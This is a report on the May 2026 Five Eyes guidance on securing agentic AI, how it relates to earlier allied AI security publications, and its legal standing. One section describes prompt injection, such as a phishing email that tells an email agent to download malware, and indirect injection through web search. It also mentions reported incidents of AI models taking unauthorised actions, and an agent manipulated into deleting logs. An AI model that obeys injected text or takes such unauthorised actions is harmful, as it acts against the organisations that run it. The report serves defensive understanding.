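# The May 2026 Five Eyes guidance on agentic AI and its place among allied AI security publications

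## The agencies, the guidance and the terms it uses

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is official guidance on securing AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks through other software with little human involvement. The directorate's cybersecurity centre wrote it with five partner agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they published it on 1 May 2026. It is meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water, and companies that build or use agents. Its main advice is to start small and keep agents away from anything sensitive.

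### The six agencies and the Five Eyes

The five countries belong to an intelligence partnership known as the Five Eyes. It is based on an agreement on signals intelligence (intelligence drawn from electronic communications) that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946 and later renamed the UKUSA Agreement. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The name comes from a marking on classified papers that reserved them for the eyes of the five countries. The agreement was secret for a long time, and no Australian prime minister saw it until Gough Whitlam insisted on doing so in 1973, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB (Government Communications Security Bureau),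 describes itself as too small to collect intelligence on every threat to the country, and draws on its partners' intelligence and technology.

An intelligence alliance is giving advice on office software because its member governments have mostly placed cybersecurity inside their signals intelligence agencies. Of the six agencies that wrote the guidance, four are branches of signals intelligence agencies and a fifth is one itself.

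The Australian Cyber Security Centre leads the Australian government's work on cybersecurity. It is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, which also gathers intelligence and conducts offensive cyber operations. The directorate's *Cyber security* lists a 24-hour hotline, alerts about new threats, and a manual that organisations can use to protect their systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security opened in 2018 as part of the Communications Security Establishment. It defends the federal government's networks, leads the federal response to cyber incidents and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. Its *About the Cyber Centre* includes banks and telecommunications companies among these operators.

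New Zealand and the United Kingdom each have a National Cyber Security Centre, usually abbreviated to NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK. NCSC-NZ dates from 2011 and is part of the GCSB. It began by supporting organisations of national significance. In July 2024 it absorbed the country's computer emergency response team, and its *Mō mātou Who we are* now lists individuals and small businesses among the people it serves. NCSC-UK has operated since 2016 as part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The government formed it from parts of GCHQ and the security service MI5. It is the national technical authority on cybersecurity and, according to its *What we do at the NCSC*, also helps organisations under attack to limit the harm and restore their services.

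Two of the six agencies that wrote the guidance are American. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the protection of the country's physical and digital critical infrastructure, according to NCSC-NZ's *Tāwāhi International partners*. It is the only one of the six outside signals intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence agency. Its cybersecurity side protects national security systems, meaning the government's military and intelligence networks, and gives particular attention to the companies that supply the armed forces.

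Together, the six agencies advise nearly everyone who might run an agent, from New Zealand shopkeepers to American arms manufacturers. This guidance has a narrower audience, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists on its website as government and large organisations and infrastructure.

### From language models to agents

Most of the guidance concerns agents built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text, including computer code and instructions to other software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Developers typically train these models to give answers that people rate highly. The agencies point out in the 2026 guidance that this differs from training a model to notice when a question lies beyond its knowledge. An LLM can therefore give a fluent answer that is wrong, an error known as a hallucination.

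Used on its own, an LLM is a form of generative AI. It produces text, as other generative models produce images, audio or video, and a person then decides what to do with the result. Agentic AI builds on generative AI by connecting the model to other software, so that the system can act on what the model produces. In the guidance the agencies describe an LLM-based agentic system as having five parts:

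- the LLM itself, which interprets the situation and chooses what to do
- external tools, meaning other software that the model can operate
- external data sources, such as web search
- memory, which holds information from earlier steps or earlier tasks
- planning workflows, which break a goal into steps

One goal the agencies mention is "minimise downtime for this server". Suppose a company gives an agent that goal. One night a monitoring program reports that the server has stopped responding. This report is the trigger, the condition the company has set for the agent to act. The LLM reads the report and draws up a plan to examine the server's logs, find the fault, fix it and check that the server responds again. The agent uses one tool to open the logs and finds an error message it cannot interpret, so it searches the web for the message and checks its memory for notes on similar failures.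 The cause is a full disk. The agent uses a second tool to delete old temporary files, then restarts the server and tests it.

With a chatbot, an administrator would have pasted in the error message, read the suggested fix and decided whether to type the commands. The agent types them itself. The company had given it a goal and left the method open, so nobody had told it to look for a full disk. The guidance lists the ability to work from an underspecified objective among the features that distinguish agents from earlier LLM systems, along with acting autonomously, pursuing goals and making long-term plans. Some agents can also create other agents, called sub-agents, and hand parts of a task to them.

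The agencies are not entirely consistent about how little human involvement makes a system agentic. In one passage of the guidance they write that agents operate without "continuous" human intervention, and in another that agents act without requiring any. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's announcement of the release, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, uses the second description. The first fits the advice better, because much of that advice is about when a person should approve an agent's planned action.

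### Prompt injection, least privilege and zero trust

An agent built on an LLM inherits the LLM's weaknesses, including vulnerability to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attack works because an LLM receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell the two apart.

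The guidance gives the example of an agent that monitors email. An attacker sends a phishing email, a message meant to trick its reader into doing something harmful. Phishing normally targets an employee who might click on a link, but this email includes text instructing the agent to download a file. The agent opens the email as part of its job. If it mistakes the attacker's text for a legitimate instruction, it downloads malware (harmful software) without any employee making a mistake.

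An attacker can also use web search to get hostile text to the model, without writing to the company. The agencies call this indirect prompt injection. The server agent described above runs this risk when it looks up its error message, because anyone could have written the page it finds. A chatbot misled by such a page may give its user a bad answer, but an agent may run a harmful program or send unauthorised emails.

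The agencies recommend filters that look for malicious instructions, but they expect controls on an agent's inputs to reduce the common risks only partially. Some attacks will presumably get through, and the harm they do will depend on what the agent has permission to do. An older security rule covers those permissions.

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Under this rule, the server agent can read that server's logs and restart it, but it cannot open the payroll database or change settings on other machines. The agencies also apply the rule to time, so an agent's credentials (the digital keys that prove its identity) should expire when the job is complete. These limits do not prevent prompt injection, but they leave an attacker who takes control of the agent with much less access.

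Zero trust is a way of building networks so that the system checks every request, wherever it comes from. Traditional networks concentrate their checks at the boundary and largely trust whatever is already inside, which helps an attacker who has hijacked an agent there. On a zero-trust network, each request from the server agent would have to pass a check of its identity and permissions, even if an identical request had passed a minute earlier. The agencies do not define zero trust in the guidance, but they list it among the frameworks an organisation can use before introducing agents, and refer readers to a publication on it by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

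Security specialists knew both ideas long before anyone deployed an LLM. In a blog post summarising the guidance, which New Business republished, NCSC-UK acknowledges that many of the risks of agents are not new, and lists access control, secure development, suppliers, monitoring and accountability as familiar concerns. It says agents add autonomy and complexity, which give attackers more to attack and make the systems harder to predict, test and govern.

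### The contents of the guidance

The guidance is 28 pages long. The CISA (2026) announcement and New Zealand's web page for the guidance, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), are both dated 1 May. The NSA (2026) press release is dated 30 April, perhaps only because Maryland was 14 hours behind Canberra.

The agencies sort the risks of agentic AI into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. For each group, they give a short scenario in which something goes wrong at an imaginary organisation.

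The guidance then gives advice for four stages of an agent's life: design, development, deployment and operation. The design advice is mainly for developers, the development advice is for developers and vendors, and the rest is mainly for vendors and operators, the organisations that put agents to work. The advice for each stage consists largely of bulleted recommendations under headings such as "Red teaming" (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and "Isolation". In a shorter section on future risks, the agencies call on security practitioners and researchers to share information about threats, develop better tests for agents and analyse whole systems rather than single components. An appendix lists ordinary cybersecurity measures that an organisation should have in place before it brings in an agent.

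The agencies' central recommendation is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They add that nobody should ever give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should begin with clearly defined tasks and extend an agent's role in steps. They should also ask whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies write, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

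The Australian Signals Directorate and NCSC-UK both repeat the low-risk limit in their announcements of the guidance, NCSC-UK's being a blog post. CISA and NSA leave it out. CISA emphasises restrictions on access, while NSA emphasises gradual deployment and human oversight. The notices are brief and the difference may mean little, but someone who read only the American ones would miss the most restrictive line in the guidance.

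After the May guidance, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a joint appeal on 23 June 2026 about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. They were concerned about how fast these models can find and exploit software flaws, according to NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). On 20 August, NCSC-UK published interim advice on agents after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that formal guidance would eventually replace the interim advice.

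Agencies from the five countries have issued joint publications on AI security since November 2023, and much of the vocabulary above was already in use by then. According to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026), the American company Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities. The May guidance came out within weeks. This leaves open what the six agencies took from the earlier joint publications and whether the AI releases of April 2026 prompted them to publish.

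## Joint authorship, official standing and the claim to be first

When several agencies put their names on a document, the cover does not show who wrote it. The agency that leads a publication normally starts the project, does much of the drafting and publishes the result. An agency that co-authors the document writes part of it. An agency that co-seals it adds its name and seal as an endorsement, but may not have drafted any of it. The agencies use these terms loosely, and two agencies can describe the same document differently.

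### Who leads, who writes and who signs

The joint publications on AI security began on 27 November 2023 with the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC-UK) *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 23 government bodies from 18 countries published together. According to its press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, NCSC-UK led the project, developed the text with CISA, and got agencies from 17 other countries to "endorse and co-seal" it. In the same release, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, described the collaboration as led jointly by CISA and NCSC-UK. In its own announcement, CISA counted 23 co-sealing organisations, including itself and NCSC-UK.

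Seventeen companies, universities and research institutes also contributed to the 2023 guidelines, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agencies acknowledge them but do not list them as publishers. The 2026 guidance has no such acknowledgements, so if AI companies helped with it, the agencies did not credit them in it.

Australia's guidance on AI supply chains shows how co-sealing can work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) released *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* under its own name in October 2025, then issued a revised edition with seven co-sealing agencies in March 2026. A companion document of the same title (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) summarises the changes. The agencies kept most of the structure, clarified some explanations and added several sections, including one on isolating and testing outside data before use.

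The news service MLex, in *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), reported that the seven had both updated the text and "co-signed onto" it. A co-sealing agency can therefore make real edits to a text that another agency conceived, though the summary of changes does not link any addition to a particular agency.

Descriptions of the May 2026 guidance differ in a similar way. The six agencies call themselves co-authors in the document, and the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre repeats the word on its web page. NSA, however, announced that it "joins" the Australian centre in releasing the guidance and referred to the "other agencies co-sealing" it, which implies that NSA regards itself as a co-sealer too. *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman,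 names only CISA and the Australian centre in its headline.

Australia clearly led. Its centre comes first in the list of authors, the Commonwealth of Australia holds the copyright, and the telephone number at the end is Australian. The American agencies probably contributed to the content too, because the guidance includes two American references that a purely Australian draft would have had little reason to include. The appendix refers readers to a software development guide from the US Department of War (the Pentagon), and the reading list includes the section of the US Code from which NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) takes its definition of AI.

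### Eight publications and their signatories

The agencies treat a joint publication as belonging to one of them. The reading list at the end of the 2026 guidance lists the 2023 guidelines under NCSC-UK, the supply-chain text under the Australian Signals Directorate, and *AI Data Security* under NSA.

Four more publications belong beside these. The Australian Cyber Security Centre led *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* in January 2024, according to a CISA alert (2024). The paper advises organisations that use AI tools, whereas NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for those that run AI systems from outside developers. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) concerns digital labels that record where an image or video came from. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computer systems that control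 physical equipment in places such as power plants. CISA names itself and the Australian centre as co-authors of the principles, and the other seven agencies as collaborators.

The table lists signatories as they appear in the documents. A country's name stands for its cybersecurity agency or another government body, with a number where two bodies signed. American agencies appear by name because the group that signed varies between documents. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the US federal police and domestic intelligence agency.

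| Date | Publication | Lead | Other signatories | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | UK National Cyber Security Centre, with CISA | NSA, FBI; Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia (2), France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan (2), New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland (2), Singapore, South Korea | 18 |
| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australian Cyber Security Centre | CISA, NSA, FBI; Canada, Germany, Israel, Japan (2), New Zealand (2), Norway, Singapore, Sweden, United Kingdom | 11 |
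| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | CISA, FBI; Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom | 5 |
| January 2025 | *Content Credentials* | NSA | Australia, Canada, United Kingdom | 4 |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | CISA, FBI; Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom | 4 |
| December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA, with Australia | NSA, FBI; Canada, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, United Kingdom | 7 |
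| March 2026 (Australia alone in October 2025) | *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* | Australian Cyber Security Centre | NSA; Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | 8 |
| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australian Signals Directorate | CISA, NSA; Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom | 5 |

The coalition shrank quickly at first, and by April 2024 only the Five Eyes remained. The British press release of 2023 had emphasized that the coalition included every member of the G7 and countries of the Global South. France, Italy, Chile and Nigeria signed the 2023 document but none of the later ones.

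Membership varied after that. Germany and the Netherlands joined the operational technology principles in December 2025, and Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined the supply-chain text in March 2026. Two months later, the Five Eyes agencies published the agent guidance without partners from other countries, and they do not explain why in the document. A smaller group may find it easier to agree on advice as restrictive as the low-risk limit, but this is a guess. The same five countries also made their June 2026 appeal about frontier models without other partners, as Reuters reported in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026).

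Even among the Five Eyes, the signatories have varied. The Australian centre, NCSC-UK and NSA signed all eight publications, but New Zealand did not sign *Content Credentials* and Canada did not sign *AI Data Security*. Neither country has led any of the eight.

The FBI signed the first three publications, including *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024, but not the 2026 guidance. Its absence is weak evidence of any change in policy, because American participation seems to depend more on the topic or the lead agency than on the year. The FBI also did not sign *Content Credentials* or the revised supply-chain text, yet it signed the operational technology principles as late as December 2025. CISA did not sign two of the publications that the FBI missed, but it signed the agent guidance.

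The table leaves out two related documents because their subjects are narrower and they come from other groupings. Canada and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, which covers keeping a verifiable record of what an organisation puts online. The reading list in the 2026 guidance also includes a G7 working group's paper on bills of materials for AI, which list the components inside a piece of software.

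### Three senses of "follows"

The 2026 guidance appeared after the other seven publications, but the order alone does not show whether they influenced it. It could cite them, reuse their content, do both or do neither.

The guidance cites five of the seven publications. Four are in the reading list at the end: the 2023 guidelines, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, *AI Data Security* and the supply-chain text. The body refers readers to the fifth, the operational technology principles, for advice on governing AI in industrial settings. The guidance does not name *Content Credentials* or *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. Omitting *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* is a little odd, because Australia led that publication as well, and the Australian supply-chain text had referred readers to it only two months earlier. The reading list does link to the directorate's main AI page, which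 includes that publication in its section of the site.

These citations are looser than those in earlier publications. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024, states on its first page that it expands the 2023 guidelines' sections on deployment and on operation and maintenance, and that it incorporates measures from *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. Its numbered references let readers trace many individual recommendations to a source. In its announcement, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, CISA also told organisations to review both earlier documents. *AI Data Security*, published a year later, states that it "builds upon" the April 2024 document.

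The agencies never state that the 2026 guidance expands, updates or replaces an earlier joint publication. Their list of "additional and related resources" includes allied publications as well as material from standards bodies and industry. Judging by these citations alone, the guidance is related to the earlier allied publications but is not a formal successor to any of them.

Carried-over content is harder to establish because it requires comparing the texts' ideas, and two texts can share an idea without one borrowing it from the other. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* recommends least privilege and a trial in a low-stakes setting, and the 2026 guidance gives similar advice without a citation. But least privilege is standard advice among security specialists, and the 2026 guidance would probably have included it even if the 2024 text had never existed.

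The 2023 guidelines divide their advice into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. *AI Data Security* instead uses six stages from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2026 guidance returns to the four-part division even though the agencies had this obvious alternative, which makes influence from the 2023 guidelines more likely. However, these four stages are a fairly common way to describe the life of a piece of software.

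The agent guidance came after the 2023 guidelines, overlaps with them in content and cites them. It also came after *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* and overlaps with it in content, but does not cite it. It follows *Content Credentials* only in time, since it gives no advice on labels for images and video.

### The claim that the guidance is third in a series

*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance the "third installment" in an evolving series of Five Eyes security guides, after the 2023 guidelines and *Deploying AI Systems Securely*.

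The table contradicts this, and it is hard to find a consistent rule that makes the agent guidance the third in the series. The 2023 guidelines were not strictly a Five Eyes publication, since 13 of the 18 countries that signed them are outside the partnership. If the series includes only AI security publications from all five countries and nobody else, the agent guidance is the second, after *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. If other countries may also sign, as they did in 2023, it is the sixth. If every publication in the table counts, it is the eighth.

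The firm may have been thinking of the link between its first two documents, since the April 2024 text does expand the 2023 one. But *AI Data Security* states that it builds on *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, so it has the better claim to third place.

NSA did once announce a series. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which the agency set up in September 2023, led the April 2024 publication as its first piece of guidance. NSA (2024) said the center planned to work with global partners on further topics, such as data security, content authenticity, model security, identity management, testing and red teaming, incident response, and recovery. *Content Credentials* and *AI Data Security* closely match two of these topics.

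Agents were not on that list, and Australia led the publication about them two years later. The 2026 guidance does cover some of the planned topics, with headings for "Identity management" and "Red teaming". Still, the joint publications look more like several national projects that partners joined when the subject suited them than one planned series.

### The claim that it is the first on agents

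Crowell & Moring also calls the document the first cybersecurity guidance from the Five Eyes allies specifically on agentic AI. *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), from Mayer Brown, another law firm, makes the same claim. Both firms limit the claim to security guidance that comes from the Five Eyes and is specifically about agents.

Within those limits, the claim agrees with the table, in which none of the seven earlier publications is about agents. In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies advised developers to restrict what an AI component can do if it needs to trigger actions, such as changing files. Triggering actions is an important part of an agent's work, though the advice doesn't use the word "agent". In the supply-chain text of March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners name agents, warn that they may have security concerns of their own,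 and tell readers to look for advice specific to the technology. Most of the same agencies published such advice two months later in the May 2026 guidance.

Crowell & Moring's headline phrase, "first joint guidance", could suggest that no other group had addressed the subject, but neither firm's more careful wording supports that. Both firms' claims would still hold if Singapore, for example, or a different coalition of governments had published an earlier guide. In the body of its alert, Crowell & Moring is more cautious even about the United States, calling the guidance "one of the first" government-associated efforts on the security of agents.

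The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 was early among official documents on agents, but specialised work already existed and the six agencies could draw on it. In their reading list they recommend a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications from OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, which publishes security advice for software developers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also launched an initiative on standards for agents in February.

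According to Crowell & Moring, three Chinese authorities, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued their own policy on agentic AI on 8 May 2026, within days of the Five Eyes guidance. It sets out standardised safety principles and promotes rapid adoption, as part of a national strategy that aims for 90 percent AI integration in key industries by 2030. The Five Eyes agencies, by contrast, told organisations to consider whether they needed an agent at all.

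### Advice, technical standards and legal duties

Official security documents can differ greatly in force. Advice recommends a course of action, which the reader may decline. A technical standard sets out requirements in enough detail for someone to check whether a product or organisation meets them, but companies can usually ignore a standard until a contract or law refers to it. A legal duty comes from a statute, regulation or contract and is enforceable. Crowell & Moring cite the European Union's AI Act as an example, because it requires transparency, technical safeguards and human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

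The 2026 guidance is advice, and the agencies set no penalties, deadlines or procedures for checking compliance. Their language sounds stronger in places, as when they call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". An organisation that skips one of these may be acting unwisely, but it does not break a rule by departing from the guidance. It may still break another law, such as one on privacy.

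The agencies describe the material as general and warn readers not to treat it as legal advice or rely on it in a particular emergency. The Commonwealth of Australia and the co-authoring agencies also accept no responsibility for damage, loss or expense that results from relying on it.

Such terms are normal for this kind of publication. The agencies behind the 2023 guidelines provided them "as is" and excluded liability except where the law requires it. The wording varies in a way that fits the difference between co-authoring a document and co-sealing it. In the summary of changes to the supply-chain text, the Australian Cyber Security Centre disclaims liability only on behalf of the Commonwealth and does not mention the seven co-sealing agencies. The disclaimer for the agent guidance covers the co-authors as well.

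Advice can still affect people who never chose to follow it. This usually happens when a body that can impose terms, such as a large customer, a regulator or a legislature, copies a recommendation into a contract or rule, which then creates the obligation. The agent guidance is easy to reuse in this way because Australia published nearly all of it under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text with attribution.

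### How the guidance could gain force

The guidance could most directly shape binding rules through American government purchasing. Crowell & Moring report that the Pentagon has signalled that it plans to set mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. Congress has directed it to draw these from existing cybersecurity reference documents to the "maximum extent feasible". An official drafting requirements for agents under that instruction would find few government documents on the subject. The firm concludes that the guidance "may well inform" the requirements of the Pentagon and other federal buyers. NSA has already encouraged organisations in the defence sector to adopt the measures.

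Some recommendations would make better contract terms than others. A buyer can check whether a supplier keeps a registry of its agents, gives each one its own cryptographic identity and records which tools it uses. The central recommendation, to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, would be much harder to enforce because a contract would have to define both terms. It would also be hard to reconcile with military purchasing. The agencies note in their introduction that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in the defence sector, and few people would call those low-risk. The Pentagon would probably adopt the technical controls without the limit on tasks.

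A second American proposal is a clause for the AI contracts of the General Services Administration, which arranges standing contracts that federal agencies can buy from. According to Crowell & Moring, the clause would require contractors to keep all relevant logs, copies of affected systems and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data.

Suppose a contractor runs an agent that has permission to delete old files, and an attacker gets it to delete the logs of a break-in. Under such a clause the contractor could be in breach for losing the evidence, whoever caused the loss. In the guidance, the agencies recommend placing agents where they cannot write to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. They do not say how long to keep logs, so the clause would have to set that period as well as create the duty. The contractor could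 then follow the guidance as a way of meeting it.

Standards offer a slower route, since NIST's initiative on agents could take up parts of the guidance. The six agencies seem to hope for this, as they describe the relevant standards as immature and present their advice to researchers as a way to help develop robust ones. So far NIST has mostly influenced the guidance, which points readers to the institute's publications on zero trust, secure software and AI risk. A NIST document would not necessarily be binding either. *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as intended for voluntary use.

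The reading list also includes the British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, a guide to implementing it, and a European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard, EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Listing these documents adds no authority to them or to the guidance. If the British government or ETSI later revised its text to include the guidance's measures for agents, a customer could ask a supplier to show that it meets the revised code or standard, which is simpler than asking it to show that it has followed well over a hundred recommendations.

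After an incident, a regulator or court might also use the guidance as evidence of whether an organisation took reasonable care, because a document from six national agencies gives an idea of what careful organisations knew at the time. Crowell & Moring advise clients to build a "defensible record" showing that they considered the risks the agencies identify. The disclaimer protects the agencies from claims, but it would not obviously stop somebody from citing the guidance against a company that had ignored it.

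All of these were prospects when the firm published its alert on 19 May 2026, and the firm named no contract, standard or judgment that had adopted the guidance. The agencies have continued to promote the document as advice. The Canadian centre issued its own web edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July. Three days later the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) published a notice on agents that "urges" organisations to review the guidance.

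## Security from design to operation

In November 2023 the agencies placed most of the responsibility for securing an AI system on its provider, a position that came from a campaign about ordinary software. By May 2026 they were giving much of the work to the organisation that runs the system.

### Secure by design

Software makers have often sold products first and fixed the flaws later, leaving customers to install the patches at their own expense. In CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), ten agencies from seven countries urged makers to take on more of that burden. Under the principle they called secure by design, a maker treats its customers' security as a core business goal before development starts, and builds the product to give reasonable protection against attackers. The product should also be secure by default, with safe settings and security features at no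 extra cost, which the agencies compare to seatbelts in new cars. They accept that this approach may raise development costs, but expect makers to save on maintenance and patching later.

In the October 2023 revision of the secure-by-design guidance, CISA and a larger group of partners wrote that the same principles apply to all AI systems, although some practices might need changes. A month later, in the NCSC-UK blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W called secure by design the "key principle" behind the 2023 guidelines.

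The agencies wrote the guidelines mainly for providers. The copy on the website of the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The agencies put the burden on providers because users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to judge the risks. For example, a hospital that buys a program to summarise patients' records can decide which staff use it, but has no easy way to find out whether someone tampered with the training data, which the provider can at least investigate.

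The line between provider and user is often less clear than this. The program's maker may have rented its model from another company, in which case the maker is both the hospital's provider and a user of the model. The agencies want every provider of an AI component to take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell its users and advise them on using the component safely.

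*CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, links this approach to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which also favours moving responsibility from users to producers. The strategy goes further and calls for a law to stop software providers disclaiming liability for security flaws.

### The four stages in the 2023 guidelines

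The agencies worry that security becomes an afterthought when a technology develops quickly, and they want providers to consider it at every stage of a system's life.

At the design stage, a provider should be confident that AI is the right way to do the task. It should then consider what would happen if an attacker took over an AI component or the component behaved unexpectedly. The choice of model also affects security, because a simple model can be easier to interpret than a large one. If the system has riskier capabilities, the provider should explain them and make users opt in.

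During development, the provider should hold its suppliers to the standards it applies to other software. It should also keep track of its models, data, prompts and logs, and document where its training data came from. The agencies also warn about technical debt, the shortcuts that speed up a project now but take more work to fix later. They expect AI projects to have a lot of it, because development is fast and there are few established practices.

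An attacker might steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves. They might also reconstruct the model, or its training data, by sending it many queries and studying the answers. At the deployment stage, the provider should guard against both, test the system before release and plan for security incidents, which the agencies call inevitable. It should also give customers good audit logs at no extra charge.

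Once the system is running, the provider should monitor its inputs and behaviour. Updates should install automatically by default. A change to the model, its data or its prompts can alter the system's behaviour, so the agencies recommend testing a major update as if it were a new version.

### Advice for users and operators

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, from January 2024, is for organisations that only use AI systems, whether they host the system themselves or use another company's service. Such an organisation, a hospital for example, can do little with advice on training data or technical debt. The agencies describe threats such as prompt injection and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), but put most of their advice as questions that a manager can answer without being able to change the model. These include whether the organisation requires more than a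 password to log in, how it will manage backups and privileged access, and whether it understands the system's limits. Another question is whether the system is secure by design, which customers can use to press their suppliers.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, is for organisations that run, on their own premises or in a private cloud, an AI system somebody else developed. NSA and its partners wrote it with particularly valuable and threatened systems in mind. It excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. It covers a bank that installs a purchased model on its own servers, but not one whose staff use a chatbot on the developer's website.

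The operator cannot redesign the model, but it can control the environment the model runs in. NSA and its partners recommend inspecting an imported model in a secure zone before running it on the organisation's main network. They also tell operators to require a threat model (an account of who might attack the system and how) from the developer, and to repeat the full set of tests whenever they change to a new version.

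The May 2026 guidance refers readers to the 2023 guidelines for design and development. Its numbered references credit those guidelines for seven individual recommendations, including checks on the data entering a system. They credit *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* for two more, on phishing-resistant logins and on backups that nobody can alter.

The 2026 guidance has no numbered references of this kind and is not a new edition of the 2023 guidelines. Claire W wrote in 2023 that NCSC-UK and CISA would review those guidelines regularly, but the Australian copy still lists its publication date as the date of its last update.

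### What the 2026 guidance keeps, drops and adds

The table shows the main subjects at each stage.

| Stage | 2023 guidelines | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, threat modelling, choice of model, limits on actions | Refers readers to the 2023 guidelines | Trust in data sources, human oversight, agent identity, layers of defence |
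| Development | Suppliers, protection of assets, documentation, technical debt | Refers readers to the 2023 guidelines | Training against attacks, evaluation, red teaming, input filters, rollback, logging, third-party components |
| Deployment | Infrastructure, protection of the model, incident plans, testing before release, safe settings | Security of the surrounding network, inspection of models, protection of model weights | Threat modelling, governance, gradual increases in autonomy, guardrails, isolation |
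| Operation | Monitoring of behaviour and inputs, automatic updates, shared lessons | Access controls, staff training, outside audits, logging, patching, unalterable backups, secure deletion | Monitoring, checks on outputs, human approval, tests of safeguards, strict privileges |

The 2026 guidance keeps most of the general measures from 2023, including threat modelling, red teaming, incident plans and least privilege, but places some of them at a different stage. Threat modelling was a design task in 2023, but the main text of the 2026 guidance puts it under deployment, in a section mostly for vendors and operators. This suits agents because the danger depends heavily on what an organisation connects the agent to, which the developer may not know. Red teaming moved earlier, from release to development, though the agencies want operators to repeat it later.

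Some familiar phrases have also changed meaning. In 2023 "secure by default" described the settings a customer receives. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners now use it as a heading for guidance that an agent should stop and refer uncertain situations to a person.

Similarly, the 2023 guidelines said providers should be able to restore their models and data to a "known good state" after an attack. The 2026 guidance says operators should be able to return to "known-good agent behaviours". Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not undo what the later version did, such as sending emails, so the guidance separately recommends making actions reversible.

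The 2026 guidance never mentions model weights. The 2023 guidelines had given them a few lines, and in April 2024 NSA and its partners gave them their own heading and called them "the essence of the AI system". They recommended encrypting the weights, storing them in an isolated part of the network and requiring two people to authorise access.

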